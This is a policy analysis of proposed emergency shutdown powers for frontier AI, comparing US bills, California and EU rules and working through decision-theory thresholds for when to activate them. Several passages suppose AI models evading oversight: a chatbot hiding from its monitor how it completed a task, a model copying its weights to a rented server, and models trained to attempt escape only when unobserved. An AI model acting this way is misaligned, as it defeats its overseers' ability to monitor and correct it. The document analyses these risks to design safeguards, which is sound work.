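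The bill also applies only to companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. An unreleased model has earned nothing, so the bill as drafted largely omits models that companies use internally. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, would have to update these definitions within 90 days and could close the gap.

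The FRONTIER Act would allow action before any harm occurs. Its trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must create the danger by helping someone build or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The secretary could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

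The bill defines "imminent" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which specifies when the risk exists but not when the harm would occur. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon in three years arguably poses a present risk. A cautious secretary would probably wait for signs that the harm was close, but the definition would permit a much earlier order.

Two hypothetical cases show how much the bills differ. In the first, a widely used chatbot hides from its monitoring software how it completed a harmless task. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order under the Kill Switch Act, but the Secretary of Commerce would probably have no grounds for one under the FRONTIER Act. In the second, an unreleased model copies its weights to a rented server and does no damage. The Kill Switch Act would probably not apply, because the company has not offered the model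 to anyone. The FRONTIER Act would apply if the Secretary of Commerce found a material risk that the model would cause mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

California's proposals add a different kind of trigger. The state would gain power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor describes as a scenario where a model can design its own successor without human input. That description would be hard to use as a legal test, because a company could assign one employee to approve thousands of automated design decisions a day and argue that humans still had input.

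ARI suggests measurements that would make such an evasion harder. Developers would report each quarter what share of their computing power goes to autonomous research and what share of the results a person examines. They would also have to show that a supervisor can still check each automated action, given the volume and speed of the work. ARI wants this information mainly to keep safety standards up to date and does not propose a cap. A legislature that wanted one could base its trigger on the same figures.

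### Evidence for an order

A trigger also needs a standard of proof, and the Kill Switch Act sets none beyond the word "determines". The secretary would have to send Congress a report explaining the determination, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

The FRONTIER Act provides for orders in two stages, provisional and final. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before completing any technical assessment. The developer would first receive notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explained in writing why there was no time. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis and reasons.

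The finding would also have to include a technical assessment, but only once the secretary had published methods for making one. A secretary could therefore avoid the requirement by never publishing any. A fixed deadline for publishing the methods would remove this incentive, and developers would know in advance how the government intended to judge their models.

Under ARI's blueprint, the officials could act at once, but a court would uphold the order only if there was "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In American administrative law, that phrase usually means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. This is a lower standard than proving that the harm is more likely than not, so it would let officials act under uncertainty.

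The FRONTIER Act describes the orders most carefully. A restriction could apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, so the secretary could, for instance, block a model's use for hacking but allow other uses. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models that developers train substantially on that model's outputs. Otherwise a company could avoid the order by making a small change and renaming the model. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and any corrective action that could remove the danger.

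The Kill Switch Act leaves more to the secretary's discretion. An order could require a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, and warn users the order might affect. Preserving the weights would help a later investigation and make the shutdown reversible if the activation was a mistake. Companies that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

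### Time limits and courts

The three detailed proposals make opposite choices about what happens if nobody acts. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would remain in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the court would have no deadline for ruling and the order has no end date, so any delay would favour the government.

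The FRONTIER Act limits how long an order can last but prevents most courts from intervening in its first weeks. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce issues a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, which an officer chosen by the secretary may conduct, and the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer requests the hearing on 11 March, the decision is due by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one, which could run for 90 days, until 14 July. The secretary could renew the final order any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

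A court could review the provisional order before a final order replaced it only on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. If the secretary let the order lapse on 15 April, the developer would have lost more than six weeks without any judge examining the evidence. A second provisional order would need materially different facts, but six weeks is still a long time for a company whose competitors are releasing models.

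The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to set a schedule within 10 days and could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying this test ask whether an official acted reasonably, and may uphold a decision they would not have made themselves. Officials could therefore respond to a new danger without fully proving their case, but a weak order might also survive.

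ARI would put the burden of going to court on the government. An emergency order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. It would then remain in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. This protects a developer far better against a mistaken or malicious order. The drawback is that an order restraining a dangerous model could expire because a judge was slow to rule. How serious this drawback is depends on the length of the fixed period, which ARI leaves open.

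An exit condition should also let an order end early if the danger passes. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to lift an order once its stated conditions were met or the imminent risk had gone. A developer could apply for this at any time and would receive an answer within 14 days. The Kill Switch Act has no equivalent, so a company that had repaired its model would depend on the secretary choosing to lift the order or on the appeals court.

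### European powers already in force

Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can warn regulators about a general-purpose model but cannot order any action. The panel sends a "qualified alert", with its reasons, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. To send one, it must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or is capable enough to fall under the law's stricter rules.

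After an alert, the Commission may demand documents and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission may require the company to reduce that risk. It may also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. An alert does not oblige it to act, and it may investigate without one.

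Frontier AI thus already has a panel that watches for danger and an authority that can respond, though neither is dormant. The powers also apply only to models on the EU market. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, so it might not cover an incident like OpenAI's. The law also sets no time limit on such restrictions, so a company would have to persuade the Commission or the EU courts to end one.

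The crisis mechanism in Article 36 of the Digital Services Act comes closer to a dormant power. A crisis exists when extraordinary circumstances create a serious threat to public security or public health across the EU or a significant part of it. The Commission can act only if a board of national regulators recommends it. It may then require very large online platforms and search engines to assess how they contribute to the threat and to take measures against it. The measures last up to three months and can be extended by up to three more.

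The platforms choose the measures themselves. That makes sense for harmful content, since a platform knows its own systems best, but it would be risky for a model that had escaped its developer's control. The mechanism is also limited to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and doesn't cover AI developers as such. Its double approval and fixed time limit could still be useful in a law on frontier AI.

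### Reporting duties

All these powers depend on someone finding out about the danger. California's *SB 53* requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, as Brookings explains in *What is California's AI safety law*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Neither law lets the office that receives a report shut down a model.

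The Kill Switch Act would also allow 15 days to report. In the invented Model Suspension Panel example, the developer reported a breach after 72 hours. Reporting after 15 days instead would lengthen the activation lag from 10 days to 22. A shorter limit would lead to more incomplete reports, but a company could correct those later.

AI laws and bills also differ on which incidents companies must report. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into other companies' computers but hurt nobody, the incident might therefore go unreported, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. California's recommendations would also expand reporting, though the governor's summary does not list the new categories.

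Broader reporting could lead companies to train models that hide their escape attempts. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company can reduce the number of escapes it must report either by training a model to stop trying to escape or by training one that tries only when nobody is watching. A developer might do the second by accident if its training punished only the attempts that its monitors caught. A government should therefore be wary of treating a fall in reports as proof that models have become safer.

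The FRONTIER Act adds a second source of information. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a federal licence. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The government would learn of some dangers even if the developer did not report them. Smaller frontier developers would not have to hire an assessor, although the secretary could still issue orders against them.

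The bill would also override state laws on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to the summary, the main targets are the California and New York statutes and a similar one in Illinois. The bill does not list state emergency orders among the measures it would override, so California might keep a shutdown power but lose much of the reporting it would need to decide when to use it. ARI would instead let states set stricter rules than the federal ones, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also describe their proposal as a floor.

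### New powers for existing officials

None of the measures that name a decision-maker creates a separate body to decide on activation. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but that official would work year-round on rules, reports and licences. The Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the Under Secretary about an emergency order but could ignore the advice.

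Giving the power to an existing official is cheap. The office already has lawyers and secure communications, and nobody has to persuade good engineers to join an institution that may stay inactive for ten years. Legislators can also follow what the official does. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days and a report on the use of the power every six months.

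But the secretary of commerce is also responsible for promoting American business, and shutting down a leading company's best model could damage exports and share prices. The president can dismiss the secretary at any time, so the decision could depend on whether the president favors or dislikes the company. Members of an independent panel with fixed terms would find it easier to resist such pressure.

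An official with many duties may also have little practice at making emergency decisions. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their models, and the government to publish voluntary standards for doing so. Neither bill's emergency provisions require officials to rehearse their decisions. ARI's plan would leave them better prepared, because government examiners would inspect developers continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The examiners would have to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that existing standards did not address.

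The laws and bills also do more to prevent false activations than missed ones. Under both House bills the secretary "may" issue an order, and neither bill's emergency provisions require a written explanation if the secretary declines. If an assessor referred a model to the Secretary of Commerce, the secretary could do nothing and leave no public record. Requiring an answer to each referral within a few days would be a simple remedy, similar to the record of decisions not to act that Rosenbacke and colleagues want from their proposed laboratory supervisor.

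Only one proposal in California would give a new institution the power to issue emergency orders. The proposal, a ballot initiative, would create a California AI Safety Commission with seven expert members, according to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). The California Legislative Analyst's Office lists emergency orders against "imminent catastrophic harm" among the commission's powers. Although this one power would be dormant, the commission would be a standing regulator, funded by industry fees, that would review companies' safety plans, issue annual certifications and sometimes delay new capabilities.

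### Broad and precise wording

Broad emergency wording could let officials punish a company they dislike. A phrase such as "serious and immediate danger" has no fixed meaning until legislators define it, and companies would struggle to prove that no danger existed. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. LawAI criticised the June 2026 order against Anthropic because it relied on improvised powers and gave the company no due process. It wants Congress to legislate even if that order was justified.

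In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, Bureau of AI extends the criticism to the November proposals, arguing that an emergency law is of little use unless people know what evidence activates it, who may act and whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. California Governor Newsom appears to have accepted the need for the power before settling these questions. He vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" in 2024 and revived the idea in September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

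The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent improvised orders by making its own procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit depends on the reason for the action, so an official who cited trade policy or ordinary national security might avoid it. The company would then have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

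Supporters of broader wording reply that a precise trigger covers only the dangers its drafters imagined. The FRONTIER Act counts deaths and damage from a single incident. If a model carried out 2,000 separate thefts of $1 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. The Kill Switch Act would cover the thefts if they were unintended, because it counts damage of $100 million or more even if it comes from more than one incident. But it might not cover an escape during a test, which the FRONTIER Act could cover.

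Critics also find high thresholds callous. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft limiting government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, and that critics accused it of letting technology companies dictate how many deaths are acceptable. That objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act than it sounds, because the figure of 50 refers to harm that officials foresee, so they could act before anyone died. The threshold would still prevent an emergency order against a model that seemed likely to kill 20 people, and officials would need some other law to stop it.

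More detailed definitions will probably not resolve this disagreement, since each added condition prevents some abuses but also excludes some real dangers. Short time limits and early court review can also protect against abuse. ARI's test of "severe harm" is broader than the FRONTIER Act's, but an official who misused it would have to defend the order before a judge within days. This seems better for dangers that nobody can describe in advance. It would work only if the government already had evidence about the model when it issued the order, so ARI's short deadline depends on the permanent examiners it also proposes.

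## The theory of setting a trigger

Legal phrases such as "substantial evidence" and "imminent risk" do not specify how probable a danger must be before officials act. Decision theory offers a way to choose that probability by comparing the harm from a false activation with the harm from a missed one.

### The activation rule

Let p be the probability that a danger is present. A false activation costs C and a missed activation costs M, and each figure is the extra loss compared with making the right decision. If the body activates, there is a probability of 1 − p that it did so needlessly, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it stays inactive, the expected cost is p × M. Activation is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to:

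p > C / (C + M)

Suppose that suspending a harmless model costs its developer and customers $1 billion, while failing to suspend a dangerous one costs $50 billion. With C = 1 and M = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The body should then suspend a model even if it is 97% likely to be harmless. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold would be 50%.

Weather forecasters use a different version of this formula. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, advise people to take precautions when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of the precautions divided by the loss from going unprotected. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, they should act above 10%. People pay for precautions whether or not the storm comes, so failing to act before a storm costs them the loss minus what they would have spent on precautions. Using that figure for M gives the same threshold.

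Nobody knows M for frontier AI with any precision. If M is 10 times C, the threshold is 9%, and if M is 1,000 times C, the threshold is 0.1%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which applies the rule to the allocation of donated kidneys, reports results for seven cost ratios, with thresholds from 10% to 91%. Legislators could likewise check whether a proposed trigger makes sense across the range of cost ratios they consider plausible.

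M should include only the harm that activation would prevent. If a model's weights are already public and an order could prevent only a tenth of the harm, M falls from 50 to 5 and the threshold rises to about 17%. A body with weak powers should therefore activate less readily than one with strong powers, unless its orders are also less burdensome.

The rule also needs an estimate of p, and a clean safety test may barely change it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much reassurance such a test provides. Suppose an unsafe model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model once in 2,000. A run of 520 prompts without a harmful output is 0.77 times as likely from the unsafe model as from the acceptable one. Officials who started with p at 4% should lower it only to 3.1%, still above the 2% threshold. By Kaur's formula,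 they would need about 1,470 clean prompts to get below it. If harmful outputs were 100 times rarer in both models, officials would need about 147,000.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suppose that a serious danger is present in 1% of quarters. A monitoring system raises an alarm in 80% of the quarters with a danger and in 5% of those without one. Over 10,000 quarters, the 100 dangerous ones would produce 80 true alarms and the 9,900 safe ones would produce 495 false alarms. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is true:

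80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

This is far above the 2% threshold, so the body should activate after every alarm, although about six in seven activations would be false. With C = 1 and M = 50, society would lose 5,000 units over those 10,000 quarters if the body never activated. If it activated after every alarm, the loss would fall by 70% to 1,495 units, made up of 495 from false activations and 1,000 from the 20 dangers it missed.

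Computer security has the same difficulty because attacks are also rare. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* found that the false-alarm rate is the main limit on a detection system's performance. In the example here, perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are true only from 14% to 17%, but reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 45%.

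A record like this could destroy the body's legitimacy. The public would see an activation about once every four years, not the full 10,000 quarters, and there is a 64% chance that the first three activations would all be false. After 13 years, the body might have suspended three harmless models and stopped nothing, and legislators could reasonably ask why they were paying for it, even if it was working as designed. A true activation might not help much, because it is hard to show that a disaster would otherwise have happened. The lecture notes *Intrusion Detection* warn that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a system.

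Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* examines weather warnings that only some people obey. If the share who obey is fixed, the best threshold does not change, because disobedience reduces the value of every warning by the same proportion. But people may obey less often after false warnings. Suppose precautions cost a tenth of the loss and, as Roulston and Smith assume for simplicity, every forecast probability is equally common. Raising the warning threshold from 10% to 30% would reduce the benefit of the warnings by 5% if obedience stayed the same. If it also increased obedience from 50% to 80% (invented figures), the benefit would instead rise by about half.

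A dormant body can compel obedience, but it depends on companies for prompt reports and on legislators for its budget. If false activations weaken that support, the body should activate somewhat less often than the simple rule suggests.

A less disruptive first step, such as an inspection before any suspension, could also protect the oversight body's reputation. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) recommends a similar step in medicine. Doctors should withhold treatment below a lower threshold, treat at once above a higher one, and order a test in between. Suppose an inspection adds a loss of 0.05 units, confirms 90% of real dangers and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms. The 575 alarms would then lead to 72 true activations and about 50 false ones, so the false share would fall from 86% to 41%. The total loss would hardly change, at about 1,480 units, because missing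 eight more dangers would cancel most of the gain from fewer false activations. An inspection would mainly improve the body's legitimacy, and it would do so only if it was quick.

### Who must agree

A judgement trigger also needs a voting rule. Suppose three people each recognise a real danger 80% of the time, wrongly see one 10% of the time when there is none, and make their errors independently. If any one of them can activate the body, it misses a danger only when all three miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But a false alarm from any one of them also activates it, so it activates falsely in 27.1% of safe quarters. The last two columns below use the same 1% base rate and the same costs as before.

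| Rule | Real dangers recognised | False activations in safe quarters | Share of activations that are true | Cost over 10,000 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 80% | 10% | 7% | 1,990 |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 27.1% | 4% | 2,723 |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 24% | 797 |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 84% | 2,450 |

Requiring two of three members to agree leads to fewer missed activations and fewer false ones than relying on one person. If all three had to agree, the body would rarely be wrong when it acted, but it would miss almost half of all dangers. With these error rates, two of three is the rule with the least expected harm if a missed activation is between about 7 and 250 times as harmful as a false one. If a missed activation is more harmful than that, any one member should be able to activate the body.

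A confirmation step can undo the benefit of a good voting rule. In the hypothetical Model Suspension Panel, the chief engineer must confirm the facts, and then three of five members must vote to activate. If all six people have the error rates above, the members voting alone would recognise 94% of real dangers. The engineer's effective veto would reduce that to 75%.

The calculation also changes if the deciders share the same information. If all three read one report from the developer and always reach the same conclusion, they are no better than one person. Under any voting rule, they then recognise 80% of real dangers and activate falsely in 10% of safe quarters. If they all judge alike in half of cases and independently in the other half, a two-of-three vote would recognise 84.8% of dangers and activate falsely in 6.4% of safe quarters. Under unanimity, the false-activation rate would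 be about 5%, compared with 0.1% if they always judged independently, so companies would get far less protection.

Adding members who read the same report would achieve little. It would help more to give one member the developer's logs, another the results of an outside test and another a cloud company's records. Members could also write down their conclusions before they discuss the case.

### The cost of delay

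If harm doubles every T days, an activation lag of L days multiplies it by 2^(L/T). With weekly doubling, a four-week lag multiplies the harm by 16, and the invented panel's ten-day lag would multiply it by 2.7. Suspending the model provisionally would reduce the panel's lag to four days and the multiple to 1.5, while a 15-day reporting limit would increase them to 22 days and 8.8. If the harm doubled every day, the four-day lag would multiply it by 16 and the ten-day lag by 1,024. Designers therefore need some idea of how fast a danger grows before they can decide what lag is acceptable.

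Harm does not double for ever. A model that copies itself will eventually run out of vulnerable machines, and some harms happen all at once. Once someone has stolen a model's weights, for instance, taking another week to close the security hole may make little difference.

The speed of a danger also determines how long the body should wait for better evidence. Suppose an investigation would settle within a week whether the danger is real, and the body could then still prevent later harm. Waiting risks only the harm added during that week, D. The body should activate before the investigation ends only if p exceeds C / (C + D).

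For example, suppose a suspected danger, if real, has already done as much harm as a false activation would. If the harm doubles weekly, waiting a week adds the same amount again, so the body should wait unless the danger is more than 50% likely. If it doubles daily, waiting a week adds 127 times that amount, and the threshold falls to 0.8%. Both thresholds would be lower if the body could issue a provisional order that did less harm than a full suspension.

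### How a trigger changes what it measures

The calculations so far assume that the monitoring system works equally well after its alarms gain legal force. But developers may change their behaviour once they know what activates the body. Mehta warns, for example, that laboratories could keep models just below a fixed numerical threshold. If such changes reduced detection from 80% to 40%, the body would miss 60 dangers in 10,000 quarters instead of 20, and the total cost would rise from 1,495 to 3,495.

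Economists have studied a related problem in banking, where regulators want to use market prices as a warning. Prices combine the knowledge of many traders, but those traders also try to predict what the regulator will do. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) showed in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* that these predictions can make a price less informative just when a regulator starts to rely on it.

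Suppose a regulator wants to rescue any bank whose shares would be worth less than $50 without help, and a rescue adds $10 to their value. Bank A's shares would be worth $45 without help, but traders expect a rescue and pay $55. Bank B's shares are worth $55 and it needs no rescue. Both trade at $55, so the regulator cannot tell from the price alone which bank to help. If the regulator helped neither, A's price would fall to $45 and the regulator would see the problem, but then traders would expect a rescue and push the price back up.

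The regulator therefore needs its own information. In this example, an inspection that estimated each bank's value with an error of less than $5 could distinguish A from B. With a less accurate inspection, the model has no consistent set of prices, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown in trading. An error only slightly below $5 may not be small enough, because a regulator that watches share prices may still intervene too often.

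Committing in advance to intervene at certain prices can prevent trading from breaking down, but the regulator still cannot intervene in exactly the cases it wants to. In the model, a second market solves this problem by letting traders buy a security that pays out only if the regulator intervenes. That security would be expensive for A and cheap for B, so the two prices together would reveal which bank was weak. Outside the model, Bond and Goldstein (2009) warn in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* that traders may have less incentive to trade on what they know if the government will act on the price.

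A trigger based on the price of a frontier AI developer's insurance would have a similar weakness. A low premium might mean that a model was safe, or that insurers expected the oversight body to suspend it before it did much damage. A body with its own access to logs and tests could tell the difference.

Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger*, study a trigger that leaves no decision to a regulator. Contingent capital is debt that turns into shares when a bank is in trouble, giving the bank a larger cushion against losses. In the version they examine, the debt converts when the bank's share price falls to a set level. Conversion changes the share price, so investors' expectations can affect whether the debt converts.

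A trigger based on a share price can make either of two opposite expectations self-fulfilling. For example, a bank might have assets of $98, ordinary debt of $80, contingent capital of $10 and a single share, with the contingent capital converting into three new shares if the share price falls to $5. If investors expect no conversion, the share is worth $98 − $80 − $10 = $8, so the capital doesn't convert. If they expect conversion, four shares split the $18 left after ordinary debt and each is worth $4.50, so the capital converts.

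Other terms can leave no consistent price. Suppose the bank's assets are worth $93 and conversion creates only one new share. Without conversion, the original share is worth $3, so the debt must convert. With conversion, two shares divide $13 and each is worth $6.50, so the debt must not convert.

Both problems disappear if conversion creates two shares, because at the trigger price of $5 they are worth the $10 of debt they replace. The published version, *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015), argued that a single price requires investors to expect no transfer of value at conversion. This would prevent regulators from using conversion to penalise risky management. But *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger* (Pennacchi and Tchistyi, 2019) found an error in the proof. When trading is continuous, a single price can exist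 even if conversion penalises shareholders, so two self-fulfilling prices may arise only in simple models like the example above. The correction does not cover conversions that reward shareholders, as in the case with no consistent price.

A dormant body could create a similar contradiction by using the same measurement to activate and to become dormant again. Suppose it suspends a model that makes more than 100 unauthorised connections a week and restores it when the number falls below 100. The suspension reduces the number to zero, so the body must restore the model, and the connections resume. A fixed period of suspension or a requirement to repair the fault would avoid this cycle.

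A trigger can also make developers more careful. If the threat of suspension reduced the share of dangerous quarters from 1% to 0.2%, society would be much safer, but only about 3% of alarms would be true. The body would then appear less competent because it had deterred so many dangers.

### Renewal by larger majorities

Since many activations will be false alarms, the body needs a reliable way to stop. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), written about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, proposed that emergency powers should lapse unless ever larger majorities of the legislature renew them. The executive could act alone for one week, or up to two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then extend the powers for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the vote, the following two 70%, and every later extension 80%.

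Under this system, a smaller and smaller minority could end the emergency. Ackerman expected this to restrain the executive from the start, because the executive would soon need its opponents' votes. Legislators who had supported the powers during a panic could also oppose a later renewal without seeming weak. But a government that needs its opponents' votes has more reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents.

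South Africa's constitution contains a simpler version. A simple majority can start an emergency and extend it once, but each later extension, of up to three months, needs 60%. Ackerman considered this a breakthrough but doubted that 60% was enough, because the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats and could have renewed an emergency on its own.

Copying the full system would require a fairly large panel. On a panel of five, a 60% majority is three votes, the same as a simple majority. A panel of nine could require five votes at first, then six, seven and eight. If each member independently recognised a continuing danger 80% of the time, six of nine would renew a justified order 91% of the time, but eight of nine would do so only 44% of the time. If an investigation raised each member's accuracy to 95%, eight of nine would renew it 93% of the time. Escalating majorities therefore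 work well when evidence improves over time, but badly if the developer can withhold it.

Ackerman would also compensate innocent people whom the government detained during an emergency. Similar payments to the developers of harmless models would spread the cost of a false activation among taxpayers, though they would not reduce the total. Developers might then be less hostile to a body whose activations were usually false alarms.

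Ackerman's trigger is harder to apply to AI. It would allow an emergency to begin only after an actual attack, because security services always describe threats as serious and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking. By Bayes' rule, a warning that is equally common in safe and dangerous quarters provides no information, so p would stay at 1%. Ackerman also rejected a fixed death threshold, such as 1,000, and preferred to let politicians judge whether an attack had killed many people and threatened to recur.

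Ackerman thought that Western democracies could recover from a first attack, since terrorism did not threaten their existence. If the first AI disaster might be far worse, M is much larger and the body should act on a weaker warning. Each renewal could still require a larger majority, so that a mistaken early order would not last long.

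## What can be measured in advance: testing, incident reports and compute

The activation rule needs an estimate of how likely a danger is, and officials can base that estimate only on what they can observe. Laws and proposals for frontier AI use five kinds of evidence: the compute used to train a model, its results on capability tests, signs that AI is automating AI research, incidents and near misses, and harm that has already happened. The table compares them in roughly the order they would appear.

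| Candidate trigger | Can a legislature define it now? | Who sees it first | How early it appears | How people could dispute or manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as a number of operations | Developer and cloud company | Before or during training | Arguing over which operations count; gaining ability in ways the law does not count |
| Capability test results | Partly: the danger is easier to define than the test | Developer, sometimes an outside tester | After training, often before release | Choosing favourable tests; demanding a retest |
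| Automation of AI research | Only loosely | Developer | Possibly before the most dangerous models exist | Arguing over the normal pace of progress and the cause of any change |
| Incidents and near misses | Yes, as a list of events | Developer, tester or victim | After a failure, often before serious harm | Not searching for incidents; blaming a faulty test |
| Realised harm | Yes, in deaths or money | Victims, insurers, police | Last | Arguing over what caused the harm |

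An early signal gives the body more time to act but is weaker evidence of whether a danger is real. A legislature could therefore attach weak powers to early signals and strong powers to later ones. For instance, the body might be entitled to see test results and logs after a large training run, but could suspend a model only after a confirmed escape.

### Training compute

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips for weeks, so the developer and the company that rents out the chips know its approximate size before it starts. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, take about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

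Legislators are interested in compute only because it is an easily measured proxy for dangerous ability, which is hard to measure. Every legal proxy, including a speed limit, covers some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. The relation between a car's speed and its danger changes little from year to year, but the relation between compute and ability changes quickly because researchers keep finding ways to train equally able models with fewer operations.

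Suppose the compute needed to train a model with a particular dangerous ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Meanwhile, as chips became cheaper, more companies would train harmless models above the threshold, and the law would cover those.

Developers can also make a model more capable at a stage of training that the law does not count. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. After pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, they predicted text about equally well, but on a measure of general capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A threshold that counted only pretraining compute could have treated the two models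 alike. Even if the law counted every stage, developers and officials could still argue about whether to include failed experiments or the compute used to generate training data.

Letting a regulator revise the compute threshold solves part of the problem. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in its stricter category, but the Commission may change that figure, and a developer may argue that its model does not belong there. This flexibility keeps the threshold a closer proxy for danger but leads to more disputes.

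A crude number that everyone knows still has some merit. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate policy, in which players had to contribute enough money together to avert a disaster. When the players were unsure how much was enough, or how bad the disaster would be, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Companies might likewise find it easier to prepare for a definite compute threshold than for an uncertain level of danger.

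If nearly every new frontier model crosses the compute threshold, an oversight body learns little about any one model from the fact that it crossed. Compute therefore seems better suited to triggering inspections, as under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, than to triggering suspensions.

### Capability tests

A capability threshold usually begins as a description of a danger, such as a model that could help someone with little training make a known biological weapon. The developer's staff then choose tests that would indicate this ability, and its managers decide what the combined results mean. A legislature could copy the description into law, but developers revise even the descriptions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes made since the previous edition, six months earlier, to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and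 chemical weapons.

Tests go out of date too. Once a model answers almost every question correctly, the test cannot show whether its successor is more dangerous. According to a thread that wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong, one Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a new model, showed that all the company's tests of AI research ability were close to that point. Harder tests soon become outdated as well. MirrorCode asks an AI agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can already complete some of these tasks that would take a person weeks, according to the June progress report from METR (2026). A law that named particular tests would need frequent amendment.

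A high score may also be a poor guide to performance outside the test. Frontier models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which suggests that they could help an amateur do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) examined whether models help novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone, and fixed their statistical plan before learning who was in which group.

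Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, or about four people compared with five. The difference was not significant, but the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although those differences could have been due to chance.

A trigger based on written tests could therefore have activated an oversight body in response to models that gave novices little practical help. A trigger based on laboratory trials would be more convincing but much slower. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had released newer models, and the trial cannot show how much those would help.

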